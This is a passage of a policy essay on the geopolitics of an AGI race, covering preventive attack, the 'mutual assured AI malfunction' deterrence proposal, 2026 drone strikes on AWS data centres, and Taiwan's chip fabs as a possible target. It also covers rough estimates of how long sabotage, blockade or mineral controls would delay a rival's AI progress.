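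In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon himself argues that AGI will provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence. The attacker could never test such a complex operation in realistic conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government could attack because it feared a disarming strike that was technically impossible.

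### RAND's four variables

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines how strong the pressures for a preventive attack would be if progress toward AGI continued. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, lists the four variables in the version RAND published.

The first factor is how much leaders expect the balance of power to shift. According to RAND, attacks are most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Few governments seem to believe all of this today. Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American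 Security (CNAS) in Washington, adds that a country would still have to turn AGI into wealth and military power, which might not always work. However, if export controls widen the American lead as their supporters hope, they also increase the shift that China has reason to fear.

The decision to attack also depends on whether force would prevent the state's decline, or at least delay it long enough to be useful. If the rival can replace what it lost within months, the attacker takes all the risks of war for little gain.

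Striking first could bring retaliation, lost trade and escalation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes it as hard to imagine that China or the United States would go to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But it notes that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and says a similar decision would be most likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at an accelerating rate. Covert sabotage would be less risky than bombing, at least until the victim identified the attacker.

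Leaders also ask whether conflict is coming anyway. In the example with war costs of 10 points, the declining state can hope to keep 30 points after a large shift if peace holds. If it expects war next year whatever it does, waiting is worth only 10 points, because a 20 percent chance of winning is worth 20 and the war costs subtract 10. Attacking today then looks much better, since it is worth 50.

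Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats both findings. The country most tempted to attack may therefore be the one in the lead. A plausible reason is that the leader already knows the technology works and may expect it to help win the war, whereas a country that is behind would have to attack a stronger rival based on a forecast.

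Import AI notes that this creates a difficulty for anyone advising governments, because leaders who don't take AGI seriously have no reason to start a war over it but are also unlikely to prepare for its dangers.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of attack to keep the peace, an arrangement it calls "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper is about superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Under MAIM, if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert interference in the training of models and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. Because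 each state would expect this, none would make the attempt. The paper compares this to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War.

MAIM is both a prediction and a policy. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), restates the prediction as three claims that must all be true: China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence; China therefore sabotages American projects, or threatens to; and the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. If each claim had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be about 34 percent.

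RAND's best-known criticism of MAIM, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), appeared in March, a week or so after the proposal. Mazarr later summarised its objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*: Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack. A state might also decide to race faster, in the hope of reaching superintelligence before anyone could stop it.

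Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear deterrence worked because each side could retaliate after being hit, so neither had a good reason to strike first. MAIM instead requires both sides to be ready to strike first on ambiguous evidence.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a government could miss a dangerous project, or mistake ordinary work for one and attack without need. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of being close to decisive AI in a given year, and that intelligence agencies recognise 80 percent of real cases but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of harmless ones. Of every 1,000 such years, 40 would bring a correct alarm and 95 a false one, so an alarm would be right only about 30 percent of the time. In the earlier example, an attack wouldn't be worthwhile even at that probability.

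Peter Wildeford, who defends chip controls, is also sceptical in his response, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The critics are most persuasive about open attacks on a nuclear power. They are less persuasive about covert sabotage, which a government can carry out on weaker evidence and without a public threshold. But covert sabotage is a poor deterrent, because a state can't be deterred by an attack it doesn't know about.

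The length of the race may also affect the danger. In the 2025 collection, Sarah Kreps thinks the riskiest period is a long stretch of uncertainty before AGI, when governments can easily misjudge each other. She thinks a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Miles Brundage answers that speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. If Kreps is right, a chip shortage that slows AI in the early 2030s could prolong the period when governments are most likely to misjudge each other.

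*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games. When the model includes risks that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse or loss of control, the players can gain reasons to cooperate on stopping the technology's spread. Sabotage may therefore become less attractive if both governments come to fear the technology as well as each other.

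### Demonstrating restraint

Patell and Guest look for ways to solve the commitment problem directly. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could.

Ordinary promises would not be enough. Governments usually make a promise believable by accepting some harm if they break it, such as damage to their reputation. But an American government with a decisive strategic advantage might gain so much from breaking its word that no ordinary penalty would stop it. Other countries normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but they might no longer be able to. American voters might not object either if breaking a promise to China seemed to benefit them. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They add that a new president might not share the restraint of the one who made the promise, and that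 the prospect of dominance could change the same president's mind.

They therefore also consider ways to make it harder for the United States to misuse its advantage. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI model's behaviour. Hardware could prevent AI systems from having certain capabilities, and new procedures could limit who in government may use the most powerful systems. Other countries would still have to check that these measures worked, and some of the more ambitious proposals depend on technology that doesn't exist.

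These measures probably wouldn't completely reassure an adversary that was certain the United States would gain, and wanted to use, a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think a real adversary would be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether the United States would use it aggressively. Suppose China put these probabilities at 80, 80 and 70 percent, each assuming the previous conditions hold. The chance that all three hold is 45 percent, above the one-third threshold in the example. If American restraint lowered the last probability to 50 percent, the total would fall to 32 percent, just below the threshold. Partial reassurance can therefore be enough, although real leaders won't calculate this precisely.

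Adversaries may also think they could catch up later, in which case a promise needs to hold only until then. This is less reassuring because chip factories take so long to build. Even in Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei would not match Nvidia's output until sometime between 2034 and 2037, so China might have to trust an American promise for a decade.

### Making an attack less useful

A country can also reduce the danger by making its AI industry harder to cripple. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend this for the United States. The country would make its AI companies, data centres and suppliers more resilient and develop defences against whatever military capabilities its adversaries gain from AI, rather than try to win the race or slow it. In terms of RAND's four variables, resilience makes attacks less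 effective, and the defences reduce the shift in power that the United States would face if another country got ahead.

Mazarr proposes a similar strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence, keep investing to avoid falling behind, and protect its infrastructure by hiding, dispersing and hardening it. Much of Mazarr's argument depends on the assumption that superintelligence will emerge in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one side total dominance. If AI research speeds up as sharply as the AI Futures Project expects, both governments could face a sudden shift before they had built much resilience.

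Protecting a data centre can also alarm a rival. A concealed data centre is harder to bomb, but a rival that can't see it may assume the worst. Spreading computers across many ordinary sites or adding backup power creates less suspicion than building a secret facility underground.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Data centres have already come under military attack. On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, drones hit two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. The explosions cut power and damaged buildings, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Banks, payment companies and a ride-sharing service reported disruptions.

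NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare* reported that Amazon didn't say whose drones had attacked its data centers. In *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026), Tom's Hardware could not at first establish whether Iran had targeted the company. Iran's Revolutionary Guard then said it had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon runs work for the American military there. Amazon declined to comment on that claim.

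Amazon divides each region into several zones with separate power and cooling, so that the region keeps running if one zone fails. The drones in the Emirates disabled two of the region's three zones at once. A design that copes with accidents may therefore fail against a coordinated attack.

More than six months later, one Amazon site in Abu Dhabi and one in Bahrain were still mostly offline, and Amazon had given no date for finishing the repairs (Hindustan Times, *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, 2026). Some customers lost data permanently (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). The long outage doesn't show how quickly a determined government could restore a data centre, because Amazon had to work in a war zone and could move its customers elsewhere. In July, Iran also claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site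 in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). If that is true, the March attack accounts for only part of the outage there.

These strikes show that cheap weapons can disable a data centre for a long time. They are weak evidence about preventive war, since Iran was already under attack and the sites mainly served ordinary cloud customers. The attacks may still discourage investment. The Hindustan Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI hadn't signed a lease by September for a planned 5-gigawatt complex in the Emirates, but the report doesn't establish that the attacks were the reason.

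Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official who wrote the CNAS report, wants the American government to examine its options for responding to a surprise Chinese breakthrough. These include stealing the technology and bombing the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, possibly before it is finished. He acknowledges that strikes could lead to a general war. CNAS recommends that officials use a simulated crisis to rehearse when and how Washington might act against a Chinese AGI project. Strikes before China had AGI would aim to prevent a Chinese monopoly. Burdette and Demelash consider that a less likely motive for an attack than preserving a monopoly the attacker already has.

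### How long each kind of attack would delay a rival

Destroying a trained model does little lasting damage if its owner has copies, which fit on ordinary storage and can be kept in several places. Secretly corrupting a training run could do more harm. Engineers who notice quickly can return to the last saved version and lose only days, but if they notice only at the end, they may lose the whole run, or about three months by Davidson and colleagues' estimate. Stealing a model doesn't delay the rival, but it could help a Chinese company close most of its seven-to-nine-month gap with American companies.

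Data centres are harder to replace, but the stock of AI chips grows so fast that new ones soon make up for the loss. If a country's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for the world, and an attack destroys a share d of it, new chips restore the old level after

log(1 + d) / log 2.6 years.

That gives about five months if the attack destroys half the chips and eight months if it destroys 90 percent. The calculation assumes that new chips keep arriving on the old schedule and that the country has buildings and power for them.

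An attack on fabs reduces a rival's compute more slowly, because installed chips keep running and those in production still arrive. The table shows the rival's compute as a share of what it would have had without the attack. It assumes that six months' worth of chips are still on their way, and that none follow for the next year and a half.

| Attack | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
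|---|---|---|---|
| Half of installed chips destroyed | 61 percent | 81 percent | 93 percent |
| 90 percent of installed chips destroyed | 29 percent | 65 percent | 87 percent |
| All supplying fabs destroyed | 100 percent | 62 percent | 24 percent |

Losing the fabs does more harm after one year than losing 90 percent of the installed chips, and recovery takes much longer. By Wei's rule, a replacement fab takes three to five years to reach full output, and its owner would also have to wait in ASML's queue for new EUV machines.

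The United States has more than 30 million H100 equivalents, and Colossus 2, the largest data centre, has about 1.2 million. To eliminate half of America's installed chips, China would have to destroy at least 13 sites of that size, and in practice far more, since the others are smaller. The American government could then give the surviving chips to its leading AI project, which would have roughly twice as much computing power as OpenAI and Anthropic together used at the end of 2025.

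An attack would also put China's own supply of compute at risk, because Washington could cut off much of what Chinese companies rent abroad. A five-month setback would not erase the present American lead, so China would have to fight a long war, striking new data centres as they opened, rather than rely on a single act of sabotage.

The United States would have fewer and smaller targets if it attacked Chinese data centres, but it couldn't reach the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad without striking or pressuring other countries. Huawei's site in Horinger holds only about 3 percent of the compute available to Chinese companies. Destroying SMIC's fabs would stop most of China's own production of AI chips, but Chinese-designed chips provide only about a third of the compute available to these companies.

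Which of these attacks could matter depends on when advanced AI arrives. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, an attack on fabs at the end of 2026 would barely have begun to reduce the number of chips by mid-2027. Only sabotage of models or data centres could work in time, and it would cause a delay of a few months. If advanced AI arrives in the 2030s, growth in compute may be much slower. At 25 percent a year, replacing half of the installed chips would take 22 months instead of five, and destroying 90 percent would set a country back almost three years.

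An attack on fabs would be most effective years before advanced AI arrives, because it would stop most of the chips the rival planned to use from being made. But at that point a government would have the weakest evidence that decisive AI was coming, and the most time to build its own fabs or negotiate. Attacking the leading-edge fabs would also mean attacking a third party, since most of them are in Taiwan.

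## Taiwan's factories as a target: the closing-window argument

China claims Taiwan as its territory and says the island must one day join the mainland. People in Taiwan have long hoped that their chip factories help keep the peace, an idea known as the silicon shield. On this view, China would hesitate to start a war that stopped production of chips it needs, and the United States would be more willing to defend an island whose chips it can't do without.

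*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that Taiwan's chip factories may be changing from a shield into a target. American export controls have reduced what China would lose if Taiwan's fabs stopped, while American AI companies still depend on those fabs. New fabs outside Taiwan will eventually make the United States less dependent too. If China's leaders wanted to slow American AI by cutting off Taiwan's chips, they would have more reason to do it before the new fabs are ready than afterwards.

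### Why China might act early

American companies design nearly all of the most powerful AI processors, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. Until then, if Beijing believed it was falling irrevocably behind, it could see an attack on Taiwan as a way to achieve unification and make the AI race more even. It would also have little reason to trust American promises of restraint, because of the commitment problem.

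Powers-Riggs and Bresnick don't predict such an attack. They expect politics to matter most in any Chinese decision about Taiwan, with AI as an additional incentive. They say it is debatable whether Xi Jinping, China's leader, expects AGI soon, and that Beijing may be betting that talk of AGI is hype. They worry that rapid American progress, continued export controls and talk of an AI race could change Beijing's mind.

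Export controls have reduced China's stake in Taiwan's chips but not removed it. About two-thirds of the computing power available to Chinese companies still comes from foreign chips, and TSMC makes most of those. A war would stop new ones from arriving, though it wouldn't destroy the ones already in Chinese data centres.

In 2026, American policy increased China's stake in Taiwan's factories. The H200 processors that Washington has cleared for Chinese buyers are assembled in Taiwan and then pass through the United States, which collects a 25 percent tariff on them, according to a New York Times report cited in *Trump Holds Taiwan's Arms, Taxes Its Chips* (Shalev, 2026). China has a reason to keep the factories running as long as that trade continues. A planned Taiwanese law could weaken that reason: Taiwan's economy minister said in October that sending restricted AI hardware to China would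 become a crime, though he gave no date (*Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*, The Straits Times).

Selling chips to China could therefore restore part of the silicon shield, but the same sales would also strengthen Chinese AI within one to two years.

### How much capacity is outside Taiwan

The research firm TrendForce expects the United States to have 22 percent of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity by 2030 (*TSMC Expands US Investment to US$165 Billion*, 2025). Evertiq (2025) reported that, in the same forecast, Taiwan's share falls from 71 percent in 2021 to 58 percent in 2030. SemiMedia cites a TrendForce projection of about 55 percent. If Taiwan's fabs stopped in 2030, the United States would then have roughly half of the remaining capacity.

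These shares probably understate how much AI depends on Taiwan. McCallion (2022), in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, writes that TSMC makes over 92 percent of advanced logic chips, those made at 7 nanometres or below. TrendForce's figure for 2021 is much lower, which suggests that TrendForce also counts older processes, which are spread more widely.

TSMC has expanded its plans since TrendForce made the 2025 forecast. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) says the company's $265 billion investment will pay for 12 American fabs and packaging plants. But over the next few years TSMC intends to build 13 plants in Taiwan and only five or six abroad. Wei said in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips* that the Arizona site will have about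 30 percent of TSMC's capacity for chips of 2 nanometres and below when it is complete. Completing it could take until well into the 2030s, since three of the Arizona fabs announced in 2025 are not due to start mass production until after 2030.

An American fab also gives little protection if its chips have to go to Taiwan for packaging. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote in 2025 that chips made in Arizona would have to be sent there until TSMC had moved key steps to the United States. TSMC's first American packaging plant may not open until 2028 or 2029, though Intel could package some of the chips before then. The United States will therefore still depend on Taiwan after the Arizona fabs open.

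David Feith, a former US National Security Council official, told a forum in Taipei in June that Taiwan's place in the AI supply chain was irreplaceable for the foreseeable future (Fan 2026, *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). The projections support him, as they show that the window will have narrowed by 2030 but Taiwan will still have more than half of the world's advanced capacity.

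### When losing the fabs would do most harm

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick don't calculate how the effect of an attack would depend on the AI timeline. The following rough estimate uses assumed numbers.

Suppose an attack stops all chip production in Taiwan, but six months' supply of AI chips is already on its way to American data centres. After that, only a share s of the normal supply arrives, from fabs elsewhere. If American compute would otherwise have grown by a factor of g each year, the share missing after t years is

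(1 − s) × (1 − 1/g^(t − 0.5)).

This applies after the first six months. The table assumes that new fabs elsewhere take four years to replace all the lost output, which is the middle of the range that Wei's rule gives for building and ramping a fab. The first column of results roughly represents an attack in the near future, and the second an attack around 2030, when over 40 percent of capacity may be outside Taiwan. The last column shows slower growth, close to the rate at which ASML plans to increase the number of EUV machines.

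| Time from attack to advanced AI | Compute missing: 10 percent of supply survives, 2.6-fold yearly growth | Compute missing: 40 percent survives, 2.6-fold growth | Compute missing: 40 percent survives, 25 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 year | 34 percent | 23 percent | 6 percent |
| 2 years | 69 percent | 46 percent | 17 percent |
| 4 years | 87 percent | 58 percent | 33 percent |
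| 6 years | 13 percent | 9 percent | 21 percent |
| 8 years | 2 percent | 1 percent | 13 percent |

An attack on Taiwan's factories achieves almost nothing if advanced AI is only months away, because American companies already have the chips they need. It does the most harm if advanced AI arrives two to four years after the attack. If AI arrives later still, replacement fabs make up for more and more of the loss. An attack at the end of 2026 would have its largest effect on AI that arrives between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030.

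The table's recovery after year four is probably too fast. It assumes that other countries can by then match everything Taiwan would have been making, even without TSMC's main research centre and many of its engineers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, TSMC has recently built or converted nine sections of fabs a year, up from an average of four. Without Taiwan, it may build far more slowly. The most dangerous period could therefore last several years longer than the table shows.

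The assumption that six months' supply is on the way may also be too high. An attack could destroy all the chips still in production, and finished chips waiting in Taiwan for packaging would be stuck there. If only three months' supply got through, the loss after one year would rise from 34 to 46 percent in the first case.

Even if advanced AI arrived within months, China might still gain something by stopping Taiwan's chip production, because running AI across a whole economy would take accelerators that nobody has made yet. The Chinese government could want to do this if it feared what the United States would do with advanced AI more than it feared the technology's first appearance.

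In the table, the loss after two years falls from 69 to 46 percent if the share of supply from outside Taiwan rises from 10 to 40 percent. An attack in 2030 would be less effective than one today but would still do a great deal of damage. China would therefore lose some leverage by waiting, but it would not face a date after which an attack on Taiwan's fabs became useless.

### What China would gain

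Cutting off Taiwan would slow the United States, but it wouldn't give China more chips. Even if American compute stopped growing, China would have to increase its own more than tenfold to match it.

If Chinese designers' output doubled every year from Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, China would match today's American total in the second half of 2030. Epoch expects much lower output. Its forecast for Huawei in 2028 implies perhaps 1.25 million H100 equivalents for the whole country that year, and at that rate catching up would take more than 20 years. In either case, American companies would probably be getting chips from new fabs by 2030.

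The earlier conversion of compute into time gives a similar result. Each halving of the American compute advantage sets American companies back about three and a quarter months, so a 69 percent loss would set them back around five and a half months, and an 87 percent loss nine and a half. The larger loss would roughly cancel their present lead of seven to nine months if Chinese compute kept growing as before. In a war it probably wouldn't, because China would lose access to foreign chips. However, if AI takes over AI research, the American setback could be larger.

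A war over Taiwan is therefore a poor way for China to take the lead in AI. It makes more sense as a way to deny the United States a decisive lead, but only if Beijing believes that such a lead is a few years away and that a delay would prevent it. Chinese leaders would have to be confident in both beliefs to accept a war with a nuclear power for the sake of AI alone.

### Capturing the fabs or destroying them

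Some American politicians and officials have feared that China would invade to take the fabs. McCallion, a fellow at Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, quotes a Chinese economist who said in 2022 that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. McCallion argues, however, that China couldn't use the fabs. Fighting could damage the buildings, and an occupying force would have trouble keeping TSMC's engineers. Even if China captured everything intact, the United States and its allies would stop supplying the machines and materials that the fabs need, above all ASML's EUV equipment.

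McCallion concludes that chips are a weak motive for an invasion. He also thinks they are a weak deterrent, because Beijing might accept enormous economic costs if it felt it would otherwise lose Taiwan for good.

His case against capture is strong, but it doesn't rebut Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, because an attacker that wants to slow American AI only has to stop the fabs, which is much easier than running them. McCallion's paper also predates the first broad US controls on AI chips for China. It came out on 5 October 2022, two days before Washington announced them, when China had far more to lose from a shutdown.

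In 2021, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College, that Taiwan and the United States deter a Chinese invasion by planning to destroy TSMC's factories if one occurred. Conquest would then bring China economic harm instead of a valuable industry. To make the threat believable, they suggested a mechanism that would destroy the fabs automatically once an invasion was confirmed.

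A threat to destroy the factories can deter a government that wants Taiwan's chips. The more the export controls reduce China's access to those chips, the less China would lose if the threat were carried out. And if Beijing's aim were to cut off American AI companies, Taiwan and the United States would achieve that aim for it by destroying the factories.

In an interview that NOWnews reported in October 2026, former TSMC research director Konrad Young warned that if China invaded, the United States might choose to destroy TSMC's plants in Taiwan and rely on those in Arizona. That choice would become easier as Arizona's output grew. American fabs could therefore make American AI more secure while weakening the protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry.

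Young says TSMC dislikes being called a shield, since a shield is usually the first thing to be hit. He also doubts that other countries would send troops just to protect their chip supply. They may have other reasons to help, such as Taiwan's position in the chain of islands off China's coast that limits the Chinese navy's access to the Pacific.

Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, argues conversely that TSMC's investment in Arizona could draw the United States into a war by giving it a larger economic interest in Taiwan. He adds that protecting Taiwan's fabs would not justify fighting China. His worry is most plausible while the Arizona plants depend on Taiwan for packaging and research. If the plants no longer needed Taiwan, the United States would have less economic reason to fight.

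### A war that has nothing to do with AI

China could also attack for reasons unrelated to AI. Xi has ordered the army to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, though this doesn't mean he has decided to invade. The Communist Party holds its next congress late that year, possibly Xi's last as leader, and both Taiwan and the United States elect presidents in 2028. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick list these dates to show how many important events fall close together. They also give reasons for China to wait, including a weak economy, recent corruption scandals in the army and the army's lack of combat experience.

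The longer advanced AI takes to arrive, the more likely it is that such a war comes first. If the risk were 3 percent a year, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of a war would be 17 percent within six years, around Metaculus' median date for general AI, and 46 percent within 20 years, close to the superforecasters' median. The true risk is unknown and won't stay constant, but a forecast for the 2040s that leaves it out is missing an important factor.

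A war of this kind would delay advanced AI, even if AI played no part in Beijing's decision to fight. Two years later, American companies could have less than a third of the compute they would have expected at recent growth rates. Chinese companies would also lose access to new foreign chips. Which country came out ahead would depend on how quickly each could build fabs and how many of its existing ones survived.

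If China's decision to attack depends on domestic politics, moving production from Taiwan to fabs in Arizona, Japan and South Korea still reduces the damage from an attack, without giving China a reason to attack sooner.

### Blockade

China could stop Taiwan's chip exports and block essential supplies without landing troops or bombing a factory, by using ships and aircraft to close the island's ports and airspace. Young says that electricity already limits the building of more fabs in Taiwan, and the island imports liquefied natural gas. Boursorama's *Taïwan se dit confiant quant au maintien des droits de douane* reports that the economy minister wants to shift some gas contracts from Qatar, which he considers relatively risky, to the United States. During a blockade, the size of Taiwan's reserves would matter more than the choice of supplier, because gas shipments couldn't reach port.

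A short blockade would have a limited effect on AI. Under the assumptions in the table's first column, losing three months of Taiwanese production would leave American companies with 15 percent less compute than expected after one year and 6 percent less after two. This assumes that the fabs could resume full production immediately. If a power cut ruined the wafers in production or damaged machines, the loss would be larger.

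China's leverage would come from its threat to continue and its ability to stop in return for concessions. It might demand an end to American chip controls. Ending them could help Chinese AI more than destroying the fabs would, because China could then buy Nvidia's processors in large numbers, but only if TSMC were still making them.

A blockade could still lead to the war China had hoped to avoid, because the United States might try to break it and a clash at sea could escalate. American leaders might also refuse to trade chips for peace if they thought decisive AI was close, since the chips would strengthen China just when the balance of power mattered most.

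### China's controls on minerals

China has a less risky way to put pressure on the United States. It mines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and refines more than 90 percent of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Two of these metals, dysprosium and terbium, are critical for the powerful magnets in electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. China also exports gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and defence systems.

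In April 2025 China began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths. In October it announced controls on five more, and on some processing technology and battery materials. For the first time, it also claimed authority over products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chip technology. After Trump and Xi met later that month, China suspended the October measures for a year.

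China has since extended the suspension of its new rare earth controls by only two months, The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reported on 9 November. Later that month, it also extended the suspension of its 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

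| Chinese measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths, from April 2025 | In force |
| Wider rare-earth controls, from October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States, from December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027; licences still required |
| Ban on exports to American military users | In force |

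The first of the two deadlines falls on the day the US-China trade truce expires. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American research organisation, told VOA that China had suspended restrictions aimed at the United States without giving up its system of export controls. Beijing can therefore reimpose restrictions quickly if the talks fail.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick see China's use of these controls as a sign that it is more willing to escalate. They add that this leverage may fade as other countries open their own mines and refineries. China then has a reason to use its control over minerals while it lasts, much as it has a reason to act against Taiwan's fabs before the window closes.

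But mineral controls risk far less than an attack on Taiwan. China can deny some licences, approve others and reverse the policy within weeks, while a destroyed fab takes years to replace. As long as mineral controls can win concessions on chips, they make an attack less attractive. If the United States found other mineral suppliers before it had moved enough chip production out of Taiwan, Beijing would lose the safer of its two options first.

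### American pressure to move production

The United States is using tariffs and market access to get Taiwan's companies to build abroad. Under an agreement from January 2026, they will invest $250 billion in American production of chips, energy and AI, and Taiwan will guarantee $250 billion of credit for further investment. A trade agreement followed in February. In return, Taiwan received preferential treatment for semiconductors and other technology, which make up over 70 percent of its exports to the United States.

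Washington can impose tariffs on national-security grounds under Section 232, but it has not yet announced any for semiconductors. The Straits Times reported on 26 November, in *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*, that Taiwan says it has secured the most favourable treatment in advance. The threat of a chip tariff can thus influence companies before any tariff exists.

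In November, the United States proposed a 15 percent tariff on Taiwan's other exports, the lowest rate in a group of 14 economies. It will settle the rate after hearings in January 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *美232半導體關稅？*. Until then, traditional industrial goods face a 10 percent tariff, with exemptions for 2,231 products. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, says Washington only wants to restore the legal basis for its tariffs after the Supreme Court struck down the previous ones. She also says neither side will renegotiate the agreement.

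TSMC also has business reasons to build in Arizona, since most of the companies that buy its AI chips are American. Young thinks TSMC is building there for several reasons, including tariffs, the American market and Washington's security concerns. The agreements probably add to what TSMC would have built anyway, but nobody can say how much.

Taiwan is giving up some of its protection before it has a replacement. Feith warned that the island could be spending too little on asymmetric defence, the kind that lets a small force resist a larger one. Shalev writes that Trump had $11 billion of weapons for Taiwan on hold when he met Xi in May and, at last report, still hadn't released them. China would have less to fear from an invasion if the United States needed Taiwan's fabs less and also delivered fewer weapons.

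For several years, the agreements would also reduce China's reasons for restraint faster than they reduced America's dependence on Taiwan. Taiwan agreed to align its export rules more closely with American ones, and once it makes chip smuggling a crime, China's stake in the fabs could shrink within months. New American fabs agreed on in 2026 will take until the early 2030s to affect AI. Washington could reduce its dependence sooner by prioritising packaging plants, which would let chips already made in Arizona reach American data centres without passing through Taiwan.
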